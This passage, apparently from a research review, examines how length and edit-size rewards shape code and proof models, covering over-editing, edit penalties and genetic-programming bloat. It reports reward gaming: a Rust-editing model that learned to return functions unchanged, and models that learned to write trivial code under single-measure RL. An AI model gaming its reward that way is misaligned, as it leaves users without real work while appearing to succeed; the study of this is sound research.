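In another case the model shortened a proof by removing an optimisation. The theorem concerns two positive whole numbers, m and n, and the proof has to rule out values up to 71 for each. The original first calls `omega` on every value of m, which settles 69 of the 71 cases, and goes through the values of n only for the other two. The short version omits that call and goes through the values of n for every m, which raised checking time from 4.9 to 74.6 seconds. A GPU kernel can slow down similarly if its author deletes the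 code that loads data ahead of time.

Gu and colleagues then repeated the eight rounds of shortening on miniF2F but kept the version with the fewest heartbeats (Lean's count of computational work) instead of the shortest. They didn't retrain the model.

| Version kept in each round | Average length | Over 10% faster | Over 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 75 tokens | 114 of 194 | 56 of 194 |
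| Fewest heartbeats | 96 tokens | 138 of 194 | 81 of 194 |

Choosing proofs by heartbeats eliminated the short but slow ones, and the average proof was still less than a third of its original length. CUDA-L2's reward already includes speed, so it should penalise short but slow kernels unless β is large enough for the gain from brevity to outweigh the loss of speed.

### Rewards for small edits

When a model repairs existing code, brevity can also mean changing as little as possible. In one example from *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), changing one line fixes the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and special handling of missing values. Both fixes pass the same five tests. The researchers call this over-editing and measured it on 400 short Python functions in which they had planted one or two small bugs. They knew the smallest repair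 for each function, so they could calculate how much larger each model's edit was, as a share of the function's tokens.

Rewarding only correctness does little to prevent over-editing and can make it worse. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on single-line bugs, rewarding it only for passing tests. The model's average edit on the training problems grew from 3.9 lines to 8.3. On new problems, the average edit shrank slightly, from 15.3 lines to 13.8, but a smaller share of the edited lines was necessary.

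Several groups have added edit size to the reward. Zhu and colleagues gave a failed repair a reward of −0.2 and a successful one 0.1 − e, where e is the excess edit size. A correct repair with e above 0.3 therefore scored below a wrong one, which reward designers normally try to avoid. Even so, the model trained with this reward repaired 78.2% of programs with types of bug it hadn't trained on, compared with 73.5% for a model trained on correctness alone. Its average excess edit size fell from 0.189 to 0.050.

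The result depends partly on how Zhu and colleagues made the bugs. They damaged correct programs in a few small places, so the right answer was always a small edit. A reward for small edits without the usual credit for correctness did almost as well as the full reward, with 77.5% of repairs correct, which they attribute largely to how they built the data. On real bugs in Java programs, training with the full reward barely changed the success rate, from 7.4% to 7.0%, but cut the average edit from 52 tokens to 35.

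Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, designed a more cautious reward. A wrong repair earns 0 and a correct one earns

$$1-\beta P$$

P is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the size of the edit relative to the other correct repairs in the group. The penalty applies only if enough of the group is correct, at least 80% in their best setting. With β = 0.05, even the largest correct edit receives a reward above 0.95. The table compares this reward with one for passing tests alone. A "minimal" repair is a correct one that edits no more lines than the reference solution.

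| Tested by | Model and language | Correct, tests only | Correct, with edit penalty | Change in edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | 3B, Python | 80.5% | 79.1% | Minimal repairs rose from 34% to 68% |
| Ke and colleagues | 7B, Python | 89.8% | 91.2% | Minimal repairs rose from 47% to 82% |
| Ke and colleagues | 3B, Verilog | 47.9% | 52.6% | Minimal repairs rose from 19% to 37% |
| Ke and colleagues | 7B, Verilog | 68.4% | 68.7% | Minimal repairs rose from 8% to 68% |
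| Zhan and colleagues | 4B, Python | 55.1% | 53.3% | Average edit fell from 13.8 to 3.7 lines |
| Zhan and colleagues | 9B, Python | 63.9% | 59.3% | Average edit fell from 11.9 to 3.5 lines |
| Zhan and colleagues | 27B, Python | 76.3% | 77.3% | Average edit fell from 7.9 to 2.7 lines |

Verilog is a language for designing computer chips. The penalty made edits much smaller in every row, while its effect on correctness ranged from a gain of nearly five points to a loss of nearly five. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which may explain why a small β had such a large effect, at least in groups where every repair was correct.

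### When a penalty on edits did harm

A stronger penalty gave worse results in an ablation on the 7B model for Python. When Ke and colleagues raised the penalty's strength, β, from 0.05 to 0.25, correct repairs fell from 91.2% to 88.8%, slightly below the result without any penalty. Minimal repairs, which the penalty was meant to encourage, also fell, from 81.6% to 77.9%.

The penalty also made one model's output less varied, much as reinforcement learning did for ProofOptimizer. With ten attempts per problem, the 3B model trained only on Python tests solved 88.4% of the problems at least once, while the version with the edit penalty solved 81.1%. With one attempt, their scores were within 1.5 points of each other. The 7B model showed no such loss.

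Zhan and colleagues attribute the drop in correctness in their experiments to the weak correlation between small edits and successful ones, which was only about 0.13 in samples from the 4B and 9B models before training. They propose instead a reward for necessary edits, which measures how many of the bugs a model repaired and what share of its edited lines those repairs needed. This makes up a third of the total reward. The 4B model trained this way got 55.3% of repairs correct with an average edit of 3.0 lines, matching the correctness of training on tests alone with smaller edits. A similar reward for GPU code would penalise only lines that a kernel could lose without becoming slower or less accurate. Calculating it would take a lot of computation, because it would require running the kernel with different lines removed.

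A reward for small edits can also teach a model to do nothing. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 to edit Rust functions that another model had written. The tasks came from real changes to open-source projects. The reward multiplies a score for building and passing tests by

$$\frac{1}{1+0.33\,D_m/D_h}$$

D_m is the size of the model's edit and D_h is the size of the human developer's. Each is roughly the number of changed characters times the number of changed lines. A perfect edit the same size as the developer's earns a reward of about 0.75. An unchanged function that still builds and passes its old tests earns about 0.6, because it keeps most of the test score and has almost no penalty. A perfect edit with D_m twice D_h also earns about 0.6, so the model gains nothing by attempting it instead of leaving the function unchanged.

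After training, the model returned the function unchanged in 19.9% of cases. Zhong and colleagues also found that it often failed to apply a renamed identifier throughout a function. Training roughly halved the size of its edits. The share of edits that passed every test rose on code by four other models, for example from 16.9% to 19.1% on code by Qwen3.5, but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on Olmo3's own code. The comparison is between the model before and after training, so it doesn't separate the effect of the size term from that of the tests.

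Zhan and colleagues measured a side effect of the edit penalty on programs that had no bugs, a case that neither the training examples nor the reward covered. When asked to fix correct programs, the 4B model trained on tests alone left 19.3% unchanged, while the version with Ke and colleagues' penalty left 43.3% unchanged. Although the version with the penalty changed fewer programs, it broke slightly more, 18.8% of all the correct programs against 17.8%. Among the programs each version changed, the share broken was about 33% with the penalty and 22% without.

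### Asking for small edits

A developer could ask for brevity instead of training a model to produce it. Zhu and colleagues tested a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" in 50 combinations of frontier models and reasoning settings, and edits became smaller in all of them. The average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

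Ke and colleagues found that a similar request had mixed effects. On Verilog, GPT-4's minimal repairs rose from 2% to 22%, but its correct repairs fell from 70% to 56%. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on both measures with the same wording. On Python, the request did not improve the 3B model's edits.

Zhong and colleagues found that prompting did not reliably make Olmo3's edits smaller. They told the model what to leave alone, including control flow, names and the style of error handling. Its edits became slightly smaller on code written by three of the models and larger on code written by the other two.

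The ability to follow instructions may explain part of the disagreement, but smaller open models also made smaller edits in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Differences between the tasks may matter more. Reversing a planted bug takes one or two tokens, so "change as little as possible" is good advice. A model implementing part of a real software change has to work out how much the change requires, and the same advice can make it stop too early.

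### Small edits can discourage new abstractions

A penalty on edit size and a penalty on total length can favour opposite choices. Suppose a program contains the same 30-token calculation three times, with the same one-token bug in each copy. Moving the calculation into a shared function would cut this code from 90 tokens to 53, using the token counts assumed earlier for the break-even formula, and a length penalty would reward that. But shortening a program by 37 tokens means changing at least 37 tokens, while fixing the bug in each copy changes three, so a penalty on edits would favour leaving the duplication in place.

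The same reasoning applies to libraries. Rewriting a raw CUDA kernel in CuTe would shorten it, if Su and colleagues are right, but would change almost every line. A model trained to make small edits would therefore tend to keep the code's existing level of abstraction.

This is an inference, since the studies of over-editing measured edit size, correctness and complexity rather than the number of new functions or library calls. Zhong and colleagues come closest to direct evidence. In tasks that only the trained model completed, they found that the untrained model tended to add unrequested data structures and helper functions. One task was to add a single branch for a new processor architecture. The trained model added only the branch, while the untrained model also defined a new type with invalid syntax, so its code didn't compile. Avoiding new definitions was the right choice here, but it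 might be the wrong one in a task that called for a new shared function.

### Bloat in genetic programming

Program length was a problem in genetic programming long before language models existed. This method scores a population of programs, then copies, alters and combines the better ones to create the next generation. The programs often keep growing without a matching improvement in their scores, which researchers call bloat. A common remedy, parsimony pressure, subtracts a multiple of each program's size from its score, as an additive length penalty does.

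Parsimony pressure often made average results worse. Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, traced this to a subset of failed populations, which could collapse into tiny programs that did almost nothing useful. Other populations performed well under the same pressure. Soule and Foster found that the relationship between program size and performance within a population partly predicted whether it would fail.

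The formula used earlier for unscored features shows why. Putting a program's length L in place of its use of a library gives

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L]=\eta\,[\mathrm{Cov}(L,s)-\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L)]$$

Here s is the score before the penalty. Average length falls when β is greater than Cov(L, s)/Var(L), the slope of the best-fit line of score against length. For the invented raw and library kernels, this slope is 0.00008 per line, the same β at which their order flipped.

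If almost no programs work yet, longer ones score no better than shorter ones, so the slope is close to zero and even a small penalty makes programs shorter. The population may then lose the longer programs from which a solution could have developed. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Parsimony Pressure Made Easy*, used this relationship to adjust the penalty in every generation and control average program size. Ke and colleagues' threshold protects against the same danger more simply, by withholding the penalty until most attempts succeed.

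Genetic programming also offers early evidence on reusable abstractions. Koza (1994), in *Genetic Programming II*, let programs evolve their own functions alongside the main code. On problems with enough repeated structure, these functions made solutions shorter and easier to find, even without a penalty on size. On simpler problems, the overhead outweighed the benefit.

In an early neural program synthesis experiment, Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues repeatedly trained a network on the best programs it had written so far (*Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training*, 2018). They found that including length in the score led to short, readable programs. Because their language, BF, has eight one-character commands and no functions or libraries, rewarding brevity could remove useless commands but couldn't move the model to a higher level of abstraction.

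### Qualities that most studies leave out

Few studies of model-written code would detect a side effect like the one Su and colleagues describe. Only 70 of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed, about 11%, measured any quality beyond the one their technique was meant to improve. The review also found that optimising a single automated measure encourages gaming. For example, some models learned through reinforcement learning to write trivial code.

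Kadam's experiments show how much the choice of measure matters. When a model repeatedly revised its code in response to an automatic checker, the code had over 60% fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines, as counted by such tools, than code written in a single attempt. But for all four models tested, a language model acting as judge rated the revised code lower than the best of several samples produced with the same number of model calls.

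Length can also distort measures of complexity. Kadam cites an analysis of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, which found that complexity measures carried little information once it accounted for size. A length penalty could therefore improve a complexity score just by making programs shorter. Kadam also cites a comparison in which language models tended to write shorter but more complicated code than the reference solutions.
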